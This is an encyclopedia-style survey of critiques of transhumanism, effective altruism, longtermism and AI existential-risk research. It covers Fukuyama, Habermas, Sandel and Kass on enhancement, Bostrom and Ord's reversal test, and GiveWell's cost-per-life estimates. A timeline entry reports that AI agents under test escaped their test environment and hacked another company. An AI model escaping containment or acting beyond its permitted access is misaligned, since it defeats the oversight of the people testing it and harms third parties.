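# Critiques of transhumanism, existential risk research and effective altruism

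## The movements under criticism and their critics

Transhumanism, the rationalist community, effective altruism, longtermism and research on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) began at different times but now share many people, donors and ideas. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. None of these movements is large, but their members helped start some of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. The movements have drawn critics from almost every political and intellectual direction.

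### What each movement holds

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, intellect and body. The biologist Julian Huxley (1957) popularised the name with an essay in his book *New Bottles for New Wine*, which described the aim as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He thought that most people who ever lived had hard and frustrated lives, and that humanity could largely overcome the causes. The modern movement focuses more on particular technologies. The philosopher Max More set out its principles in 1990 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Two other philosophers, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The association argued that applied reason could end ageing and greatly strengthen human faculties, and that everyone should have access to the means.

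The rationalist community is the network that grew around LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and related blogs. Its members hold that people make predictable errors of judgement, which psychologists call cognitive biases, and that practice and probability theory can correct some of them. They also expect better reasoning to help people get more of what they want out of life. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and this became one of the community's main concerns. Rao (2026), a blogger who has moved in nearby intellectual circles for almost twenty years, recalls in *EA Safety* when what is now a "powerhouse institutional landscape" was a single personal blog.

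Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how money and time can do the most good, and acts on the answer. Its roots go back to 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published an argument that anyone would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child and that distance makes no moral difference, so people should also give up comforts to save children in other countries. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the organisations that followed. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to launch GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does with its money. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

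The other half of the case for EA is empirical. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that some charities do hundreds of times more good than others, so the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. He cites GiveWell's own figures: donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the organisations it recommends, and GiveWell estimates that this money will save over 340,000 lives. That comes to roughly $7,600 a life.

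At that price, a banker who gave away $76,000 a year would save about ten lives a year, quite possibly more than if she quit to hand out mosquito nets herself. This is the reasoning behind earning to give, the practice of taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. In its early years the movement steered talented students towards finance and consulting for this purpose. The best-known person to take the advice was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he went into finance to make a fortune to give away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 amid fraud.

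### Expected value, the far future and AI

Effective altruists often have to choose between a certain benefit and a small chance of a much larger one. They usually compare such options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can buy mosquito nets that will certainly save 10 lives, or fund a vaccine project that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 5,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The nets have an expected value of 10 lives, and the vaccine project has an expected value of 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 50 lives. A donor who maximises expected value therefore funds the vaccine project, despite a 99 per cent chance that the money will achieve nothing.

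A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of the eight billion people alive today has an expected value of 8,000 lives, and the figure is vastly larger if a donor also counts everyone who might be born later. Much of the dispute over the movements is about whether this arithmetic is a sound guide to action. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, the effective altruists who responded were on average neutral about being "roughly risk-neutral" if it made them more likely to have no impact at all, though they leaned towards supporting low-probability, high-impact work.

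Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding one. MacAskill and Ord coined the word "longtermism" around 2017, drawing on earlier work by Bostrom and Nick Beckstead. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be far more of them, and that what people do now can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. Preventing extinction is the obvious application, but a longtermist might equally try to improve the values or institutions that later generations will inherit.

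Researchers who work on existential risk from AI study whether AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one. The worry is older than the movements that now promote it. Alan Turing raised it in the 1950s, and in 1965 the British cryptologist I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intellect far behind. Those who take the risk seriously argue that such a machine might pursue goals its makers never intended and that humans might be unable to stop it, so people should find reliable ways to control it before anyone builds it.

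It is debatable how much this last concern owes to longtermism. One reader of the EA survey pointed out that people who expect dangerous AI within ten years need no argument about unborn generations to be worried. The survey team replied that respondents who rate AI safety highly give almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the survey counted all "global catastrophic risks" as longtermist, whatever the respondent's reason for caring about them. But the survey also found that people who agree that the very long-term future matters most are more likely to put AI first, and the wording of the categories does not explain that result. So longtermism and concern about AI tend to occur together, even though neither requires the other.

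### Where the movements overlap and where they part

Several people have belonged to more than one of these movements. Bostrom helped to organise transhumanism before his work on existential risk inspired the longtermists. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, now works at the AI company Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and was once the roommate of her brother Dario, now its chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization", while Dario Amodei says he does not belong to EA.

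The institutions also share donors. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, lists Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among EA's patrons. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), and Tallinn helped to develop Skype. Both have also supported rationalist organisations or writers. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic.

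Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They point to career advice, web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. A student could discover the subject on a forum, get career advice and compete for a prize, all within the same circle of people.

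Many effective altruists, however, have little to do with AI. About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 survey, and AI risks tied with global health and poverty at the top. Thirty-five per cent called AI risks a top priority, and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty. When Pedersen and Moss asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents on average gave about 37 per cent to people alive now, 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 24 per cent to animals. They split into two camps on longtermism itself.

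Priorities varied with respondents' engagement in the movement. Those who described themselves as highly engaged gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to people alive now, while the less engaged gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent respectively. An outsider who mostly meets the movement's leaders and full-time staff will therefore get a somewhat exaggerated impression of how much its members care about AI. Members' priorities have nevertheless shifted towards AI. Global health led clearly in 2015, and Rethink Priorities, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that only AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since they were added to the list.

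*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development has for many years received "much more money than AI". Robinson gave no figures, and he has an obvious interest in saying this while the movement is under attack over AI. Olvera, a member of the movement, similarly complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the public judges it by its loudest minority, even though it has paid for malaria medicine, vaccinations and campaigns for cheaper housing, and many members, including some in AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

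The boundaries of AI safety are also unclear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, though they note that safety researchers often talk in ways that do not fit this definition. By this definition, an engineer who checks a medical system for dangerous errors is an AI safety researcher, even if she has never heard of LessWrong. Many people in the field belong to none of the movements. Nobody seems to have counted them, so confident statements about what "AI safety people" believe tend to be based on personal acquaintance. From here on, "AI safety" refers only to research and advocacy that aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI.

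Not all transhumanists are Californian futurists. The Mormon Transhumanist Association was founded in 2006, and that same year libertarians and left-liberals fought over the direction of the World Transhumanist Association.

### The critics

Philosophers mostly attack the arguments. Some doubt that anyone can foresee what an act will do centuries from now. Others reject any rule that lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh guaranteed help to people in need. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial that ran under that title in the Hindustan Times, argues more generally that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a faulty step, but that effective altruists tend to enjoy the strange conclusion and keep it.

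Humanist and religious writers have focused on transhumanism. Some think that mortality and dependence on others give human life much of its meaning, while others regard human nature as a gift that people should not redesign. AI ethics researchers, who study present harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour, object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist in this group, and the philosopher Émile Torres treat all these movements and a few older ones as a single bundle, which they named with the acronym TESCREAL.

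Critics on the political left complain mainly about wealth and power. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes EA, especially its longtermist wing, as close to a "moral permission structure" for the very rich, who can present the pursuit of a fortune as a service to mankind. The article grants that this is not true of everyone in the movement and that some members fund worthy projects. Other critics say that effective altruists prefer small, measurable improvements and do not address the political causes of poverty.

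Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and think that restraint does more harm than good. American nationalists fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. They also object to EA on moral grounds. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a piece in a partisan newsletter, says that EA puts "utility" above family, God and country.

Other critics belong to these circles or used to. Torres recalls strongly disagreeing in 2019 when a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called effective altruism "the devil", but came to agree a few months later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder criticism. It argues that researchers who feared existential risk from AI escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world outside it, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

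Some of these charges contradict each other. Some critics say that AI safety serves the AI companies, because talk of godlike machines makes their products look impressive and strict rules would burden smaller rivals. Accelerationists say that AI safety is meant to stop the same companies. But the charges may fit different people, since an engineer who joined Anthropic to build AI carefully and an activist who wants Anthropic closed can both call themselves effective altruists. They may even fit one person at different times. Dario Amodei co-founded an AI company and later asked the industry to slow down.

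Other criticisms only seem to contradict each other. Critics on the right describe a left-wing movement, critics on the left describe a creed for billionaires, and both are partly right. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites survey figures in which 70 per cent of members lean left, while much of the money comes from a handful of technology fortunes. Contradictions among the critics therefore do little to clear the movements, but they are a reason to ask which people each charge concerns.

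### From Huxley to the autumn of 2026

- **1957:** Huxley publishes "Transhumanism".
- **1965:** Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- **1972:** Singer publishes "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the essay with the drowning child.
- **1992:** More and a colleague found the Extropy Institute.
- **1998:** Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
- **2006–2009:** Yudkowsky writes the blog posts that become the rationalists' core texts, and launches LessWrong.
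- **2007–2011:** GiveWell and Giving What We Can open, and effective altruism gets its name.
- **2015:** Elon Musk, who fears advanced AI, helps to create OpenAI as a safeguard against it.
- **Around 2017:** MacAskill and Ord coin "longtermism".
- **2022:** FTX goes bankrupt, and EA loses one of its largest donors and much of its reputation.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that AI agents under test escaped their test environment and hacked another company.
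- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Three days later Amodei publishes an essay that calls for slower development. President Trump dismisses such warnings as a "hoax", as Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports, and the Department of War posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

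## Objections to transhumanism

The best-known objections to transhumanism concern enhancement, the use of medicine or genetics to improve a healthy person's abilities rather than to cure a disease. Most date from the decade after Dolly the cloned sheep made headlines in 1997. They mainly concern parents choosing their children's genes, since it is harder to say what is wrong with an adult taking a safe drug to improve her memory.

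*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) calls the two sides of the debate over human enhancement transhumanists and bioconservatives. In Bostrom's account, transhumanists would let adults decide about enhancement for themselves and parents normally decide for their children. They accept that this might eventually lead to posthumans, beings with indefinite healthy lifespans and far greater intellects than anyone today. Bioconservatives generally oppose using technology to change human nature and often want broad bans, but they disagree about why.

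### Human nature as the basis of equal rights

Fukuyama (2004) argues in *Transhumanism* that acceptance of equal rights depends on a belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. The American Declaration of Independence called all men equal but left out women and black people, and rich societies accepted only after long political fights that simply being human entitles a person to equality before the law. Transhumanists want to modify the human essence. If they succeed, Fukuyama argues, the enhanced may claim superior rights, and nobody knows what rights the people left behind will keep.

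The weak point of Fukuyama's objection is the human essence it relies on, which he called "Factor X" in a 2002 book and did not reduce to any single capacity. If Factor X were something like the ability to reason, posthumans would have it too, while some severely disabled humans would not. If it is just membership of the species, he needs to explain why altering a few genes would take it away. Bostrom replies that moral status is not a limited resource. Western societies extended it to women and to people of other races without taking it from anyone else, and he thinks they could extend it to posthumans.

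Fukuyama could drop his claim about a human essence and still predict that people will stop treating each other as equals once the gaps between them are large enough. Bostrom answers that laws already protect people of very unequal abilities. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. This is reassuring about modest enhancements but much less so about radical ones. Bostrom himself says that anyone who wanted to create a being able to take over the planet would first have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

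Fukuyama also argues that our good traits depend on our bad ones. He says that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. He concludes that changing one trait will change others in ways no one can foresee. This is a good reason to go slowly, but it does not show that every change would be for the worse.

### The child as author of its own life

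In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) starts from what people need in order to deal with each other as moral equals, rather than from a claim about a fixed essence. A person's yes or no to a demand counts because it is her own, so she must be able to see herself as the author of her life. Habermas thinks this depends on her distinguishing what she is from what others have made of her, and that she can do so because her body had a natural beginning that no other person controlled. If she then learns that her parents designed some of her traits, she discovers that part of what she took for her own nature is someone else's project.

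Parents also shape their children through upbringing, but Habermas argues that upbringing works through communication. Parents who push a daughter towards the violin give her reasons, or at least could, and as a teenager she can reject them and stop playing. She cannot respond in this way to a gene her parents chose, because they made their intention part of her body before there was anyone to reason with.

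Habermas allows genetic treatment of disease because a doctor can presume that the future patient would consent. In *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of the book, Levy interprets him as permitting only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects. But Habermas also writes that strengthening the immune system or prolonging life is consistent with the aims of medicine. If so, his argument allows one of the things transhumanists want most, and is mainly an objection to parents choosing musical or mathematical talent for their children.

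Habermas accepts that genes need not determine a life, that a child may happily adopt her parents' plan, and that people might not be troubled to learn that they were designed. His argument requires only the possibility that some will be troubled. Bostrom replies that a designed child has as many choices as one whose genes came from chance, and more if the changes made her healthier or cleverer. He recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children who learned that they were conceived in a test tube.

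The comparison with in vitro fertilisation (IVF) partly weakens the psychological claim, but IVF parents wanted a child and did not specify what it should be like. Habermas is concerned with who made a choice for the child and whether she can ever contest it, so the number of choices open to her does not affect his objection.

Others object to how Habermas reaches his conclusion. He had long held that philosophy should work out fair rules and leave questions about the good life to individuals. *Ruptured formalism*, a review in Radical Philosophy, points out that he now has to address such questions himself. Moss (2006), in *Contra Habermas and towards a critical theory of human nature*, calls the result an ethics of abstention and considers it worse than the problem it is meant to solve.

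### Life as a gift

In *The Case Against Perfection* (a 2004 essay, expanded into a book in 2007), Sandel rejects the argument from autonomy. He argues that no child chooses its genes, and that a child who is not designed is still "at the mercy of the genetic lottery". He adds that the argument cannot explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. He does not think fairness is the problem either, because some athletes have always had better genes than others.

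Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he calls a drive to mastery. He thinks people live better when they recognise that their talents are not wholly their own doing and that not everything in the world is theirs to reshape. In his view, parents learn this by loving children whose qualities they could not choose. He calls it "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. Curing a sick child is compatible with this openness, since it lets the child's natural abilities flourish.

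Michael Sandel expects three losses if people stop seeing talents and children as gifts. Parents would become less humble. People would be held responsible for so much that it became a burden. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Solidarity would also weaken, because successful people have reason to share their wealth only while they see their talents as luck.

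The argument about solidarity is weaker than it looks. A woman whose parents bought her a talent for mathematics did no more to earn it than one who inherited it by chance, so she has just as much reason to share what it brings her. Sandel may still be right that she would feel less obliged to share, but that is a guess about psychology. The argument about responsibility is stronger, because once a test exists, parents who decline it have made a choice that others can blame them for.

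Bostrom responds to talk of gifts by saying that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, and that people sensibly refuse ones such as cancer, malaria and dementia. Sandel would refuse these too, so the dispute is about what to do with an ordinary, healthy endowment. Sandel has to explain why gratitude is the right response to that endowment if nobody gave it.

Religious critics of transhumanism argue from the belief that God gave humans their nature. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, describes human intelligence as a gift from God and ties it to the body and to relationships with others. On that view, AI is a product of human intelligence, not another form of it, and people who hope to leave the body behind misunderstand what a person is. The argument will persuade few people who do not share its premises, and believers also disagree about transhumanism.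 The Mormon Transhumanist Association, for example, regards technology as one of the means of fulfilling God's purposes.

### Can disgust be a form of knowledge?

The American bioethicist Leon Kass published his most famous essay, an argument against human cloning, in 1997. In an expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thinks that in crucial cases disgust expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples are incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, sex with animals and eating human flesh. He argues that few people could give an argument that matches their horror at these things, and that nobody thinks the horror suspect for that reason. Kass concludes that widespread revulsion is evidence of a wrong, and that those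 who want to dismiss it as superstition must prove their case.

BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes how other bioethicists have ridiculed Kass's appeal to disgust as an attempt to slow progress with irrational feelings, which evolved to protect people from things like spiders. The ridicule is partly misplaced, because almost everyone relies on moral reactions they can't fully justify, such as the feeling that it is obviously wrong to let a child drown. The main difficulty is that many white Americans once felt a similar horror at interracial marriage. Kass needs some way to tell wise disgust from prejudice, and the only way seems to be to look for reasons, which disgust was supposed to make unnecessary.

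He also argues, apart from disgust, that cloning would confuse a child's identity, because the child would be a twin of its own parent. It would turn procreation into manufacture and give the maker despotic power over the child. The first objection does not apply to enhancement, since an enhanced child is not a copy of anyone. The other two do, but they are close to what Habermas and Sandel say, and their merit does not depend on disgust.

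### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with poor service, chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the first group preferred the service they already had, and under 6 per cent chose the second group's cheaper, less reliable service. Yet 58 per cent of the second group wanted to keep that service.

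Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. If someone thinks that raising it would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, she must believe that the present level is better than any nearby level. That can be true, but it isn't true of most levels, so she needs to explain why it is true of this one.

Suppose a safe and cheap drug would let every adult remember 20 per cent more of what they read and hear. A critic fears that people would brood over old quarrels, and that examiners would set harder exams until nobody had gained anything. Yet she would almost certainly not welcome a drug that made everyone remember 20 per cent less. Her point about exams fails because the same reasoning implies that losing memory would be harmless if everybody lost it, and few people believe that.

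Her point about brooding is better, because forgetting has uses. She might say that natural selection has already struck the right balance. Bostrom and Ord reply to arguments of this kind that our ancestors did not need to read or pass exams. They add that a more powerful brain uses more energy, which mattered more when food was scarce, and that natural selection favours reproduction, which is not the same as a good life. She might instead appeal to the disruption of change, such as new school curricula, but a society goes through that once and keeps the benefit. She could also appeal to unknown risks, but then she would have to count unknown benefits as well. To meet the challenge, she would need evidence that people with somewhat better memories than average live worse lives, and that people with somewhat worse memories do too.

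Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. In their example, a chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's memory, and no one can remove it. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently improves memory just enough to make up for the loss, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so memories will become better than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add more of the chemical to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without the chemical ever being in the water. Someone who accepts one outcome and rejects the other needs to find a relevant difference in the consequences.

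The test does catch real inconsistencies. In *Beyond Therapy*, a report with a foreword by Kass, the President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less. The Council noticed that this might be a reason to undo some of the past century's gains in life expectancy. It said that it would not want that and that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal, but it did not pursue the question further.

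### What the test leaves out

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for objections about consequences, and they say it cannot fully deal with an objection like Habermas's. They still try to apply it, asking whether it would be good for parents to have less control over their children's traits if it would be bad for them to have more. Habermas can decline the question because his objection does not depend on the amount of control. He accepts strict parents and rejects even a single gene designed for musical talent, because a child can argue with parents but not with a gene.

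Sandel can answer yes, because he already thinks that ambitious parents control their children too much. He criticizes private tutors and stimulant drugs as well as genetic enhancement. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that his view may therefore pass the test. But passing shows only that a view is free of one particular bias, and Sandel still has to persuade parents who see nothing wrong with shaping their children through activities such as piano lessons.

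The test is also less informative about very large changes. Bostrom and Ord themselves note that a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. This matters for the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who accepts moderate enhancement but argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) against the radical kind, which would take people far beyond anything humans can do now. Agar thinks some values depend on the species of whoever holds them. Humans greatly value their friendships, projects and sports, but a being with a vastly greater mind might find them pointless. People who become such beings may gain a lot by posthuman standards and still lose most of what they now have reason to care about.

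Bostrom and Ord compare enhancement to growing up, which also changes people profoundly and which nobody regrets on a child's behalf. The comparison is fair up to a point, but adults already know the form of life that children grow into and can judge it, while nobody can judge posthuman life from experience.

Susan Levin, another philosopher, doubts that the traits transhumanists want to enhance can be raised in isolation. In *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021) she argues that transhumanists rely on a dated picture of the mind in which reason and emotion are separate, and that they exaggerate what genes can do for complex traits. She also objects that they value reason too highly and leave too little room in their ethics for other parts of a good human life. Bostrom and Ord are not committed to the cruder claims, since they say that intelligence may be several abilities and simply assume that the intervention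 is safe. Levin's criticism weakens confident forecasts more than it weakens their argument, but transhumanists need those forecasts to make a case for funding or new laws now.

### Who would benefit

Fukuyama warns that biotechnology will probably be out of reach for people in poor countries. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, reports the broader complaint that new technologies will not solve inequality or social injustice. Sandel takes the worry about unequal access less seriously than most critics do, because a government could subsidise enhancement for the poor.

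Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to inequality. If it would be bad to make only the rich more intelligent, they ask, would it be good if the rich suffered slight brain damage? They add that only elites could once read, and that this was no reason to stop teaching anyone. An egalitarian can reply that brain damage is bad because it hurts people and helps nobody, while enhancement for the rich might be bad because it gives them more power over everyone else. Neither reason requires her to think that the present level of intelligence is ideal. Literacy did spread beyond elites, but this took centuries, and whether the second reason is strong enough depends on how fast the price of enhancement falls.

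### Liberal eugenics

Liberal eugenics is the view that parents may choose their children's genetic traits, provided the state does not tell them what to choose. Agar defended it before he wrote against radical enhancement, and he added that parents should choose only traits that would be useful whatever life the child led. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which parents place orders and no central authority decides what future people will be like.

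Defenders of transhumanism think the old eugenics was evil because it was coercive. Governments sterilised and locked up people they judged unfit. They argue that if parents choose freely, nobody loses the right to have children, and families with different tastes will make different choices. Bostrom goes further and regards reproductive freedom as the best protection against a state that wants to design its citizens.

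Sandel replies by comparing two sperm banks. Robert Graham, a philanthropist who wanted to improve humanity's "germ plasm", opened one in 1980 and hoped to stock it with the sperm of Nobel laureates. California Cryobank has no such mission and only tries to please its customers, yet its ideal donor is six feet tall, with a college degree, blond hair and dimples. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by the first bank should be troubled by the second, since both treat children as products. The example also casts doubt on the hope that free choice will preserve variety.

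Habermas objects that the freedom to choose a child's genes belongs to the parents. The state does not coerce them, but the child has no more say than she would under a government programme. A child whose genes came from chance has no say either, so the objection depends on whether it matters, as Habermas claims, that another person chose the genes.

Some defenders would give the state a role. Allen Buchanan and three other bioethicists argue that justice may require genetic improvement if its benefits and burdens are fairly shared, and John Rawls wrote that a society should take steps to prevent "the diffusion of serious defects". Making improvement a duty would require someone to decide what counts as a defect.

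Disability scholars have pressed that question hardest. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that much of the disadvantage of disability comes from how other people have arranged the world, and that parents who reject an embryo or fetus over one trait judge the whole future person by that trait. The IEB, a European bioethics institute, similarly warns that when doctors routinely recommend selection and public health services pay for it, some lives may come to seem less worth living. Defenders answer that preventing a condition need not express contempt for those who have it, just as a woman who takes folic acid to protect her baby from spina bifida insults nobody. But folic acid makes a particular child healthier, whereas selection changes which child is born.

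In 2025 the American companies Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling this kind of selection to couples using IVF, in the form of genetic scores for their embryos. Nucleus and Herasight offered predictions of intelligence as well as disease, and Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". This is fairly close to Nozick's supermarket, except that customers can choose only from the embryos they have.

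That exception weakens Habermas's objection, because nobody has altered the child's genes. She also cannot complain that her parents should have left her alone, since without the selection she would probably not exist. Kass dismisses this reasoning as philosophical cleverness and points out that people can clearly wrong a child in the way they conceive it. Sandel's objection is unaffected because it concerns the parents. Couples who pay for a prediction of high intelligence may find it harder to be content with a child of average intelligence, and many will have such a child because the scores predict little about any one child.

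## Objections to effective altruism as a way of giving

Critics of effective altruism mostly object to how its members decide where money should go, and to what they overlook in the process. Few object to saving a child from malaria. Much of the dispute goes back to Singer's essay about the drowning child.

### Singer's argument

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) begins with the nine million refugees of the crisis in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, and how little richer countries had done for them. Britain had given less than £15 million, while its share of Concorde's development costs had passed £275 million. Singer argues from the premises that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

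Singer's example of a drowning child illustrates the second premise. He adds that the duty to wade in is no weaker when others stand by and do nothing, so a donor can't excuse herself by pointing to people who haven't given. If he is right, people have a duty to give to famine relief, and it is wrong to spend that money on clothes just to look good.

Singer thinks people should keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees they are helping. He also offers a weaker principle, under which they need only give up things without moral significance. He later conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that people can evade the weaker principle too easily, since someone might sincerely think that dressing well is morally significant. Members of Giving What We Can pledge 10 per cent, far less than Singer's own view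 demands.

Singer says little about which charity to choose, though he remarks in a postscript that aid should take whatever form is most effective. GiveWell tries to work out which form that is.

### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell (2024) explains how $3,000 could save one life in Nigeria. The money pays for 2,189 monthly courses of preventive malaria medicine at about $1.37 each. A child needs 4.4 courses on average for the malaria season, so the donation covers 498 children. Without the medicine, about 4.1 of these children would die of malaria in a year, 2.9 of them during the season. Studies suggest the medicine prevents 46 per cent of the deaths during the season, or 1.3 lives. GiveWell then lowers the figure to 1.0 because it expects other funders to respond by moving some of their money elsewhere.

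The cost of saving a life differs between programmes and places. GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, puts the average at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell's largest grant, made in May 2026 and described in its *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), provides $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. It thinks the number of extra nets reaching people will be only about half of the 92 million, mainly because another funder would have bought some anyway.

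GiveWell also has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes, so it assigns a relative value to each kind of benefit. Its benchmark is the good that cash does for people who live on $2.15 a day, and it currently funds only programmes that do at least six times as much good per dollar. It rates the Congolese grant at about 16 times the benchmark, but the middle half of its range runs from 5.4 to 20.8.

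GiveWell calls these numbers "extremely rough" and has found sizeable mistakes in them. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that it had underestimated how many people would get nets without its campaigns, and that correcting this cut its estimate of nets' cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 per cent. Its *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* says that the main model for nets had grown to 225 lines and that this complexity probably led to at least two errors. The evidence for vitamin A comes from many trials, but in *Podcast Episode 27* (2026) GiveWell acknowledges doubts about whether decades-old results still apply and whether journals favoured positive findings.

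*Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, a post by an outside reader of GiveWell's research, also raised doubts, pointing out that recorded malaria had risen in the DRC and four other countries as more people got nets. GiveWell relied on randomised trials instead of those records. It did check Congolese survey data before the 2026 grant, and GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that net campaigns reduced child deaths. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, children born in the year after a campaign had 16 per cent lower mortality, but the margin of error includes no effect. The evidence is firmer when GiveWell pools all children born after a campaign. These results fit the trials but leave much uncertainty about how many lives the nets save.

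A critic can dispute such numbers and still want donors to compare charities. Such a critic would want GiveWell to count any harm it has missed and perhaps fund something else. Other critics think ranking charities on a common scale is itself a mistake, so correcting the numbers would not satisfy them. Many critics make both objections, but a reply to one seldom answers the other.

### Measurement and politics

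In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of a book by MacAskill, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued that effective altruists ask what one more donor can do in the world as it is, and so leave alone the deeper sources of misery, such as war, debt and exploited labour. The methods they trust most add to the problem, because researchers can compare villages with and without bed nets but can't run a trial in which half of the world's countries get honest courts.

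Singer's own example gives her some support, because politics both caused the refugee crisis and ended it. He records in a footnote that India went to war so that the refugees could return home. But nine million people needed food in the meantime, and an ordinary donor in London could help feed them while having very little influence on the war.

Iason Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and its Critics* (2017) adds an objection about fairness. He imagines a donor who must choose between two programmes. One lifts literate men in cities out of poverty with great success. The other works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are worse off and harder to help. A donor who maximises total welfare picks the first, and Gabriel thinks this neglects the claims of the people in greatest need. An effective altruist can meet the objection by giving extra weight to benefits for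 the worst off. She would still rank charities, but different ones would come first.

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Alice Crary argued that nobody can see what matters morally from a detached, impartial standpoint, and that people who try to will miss the value of movements for social change. In *Debate about Effective Altruism* (2024), she argued that effective altruism's ideas of reason and evidence amount to a technical programme of randomised trials and measures borrowed from welfare economics, and are not those of common sense. She concluded that people should abandon effective altruism altogether.

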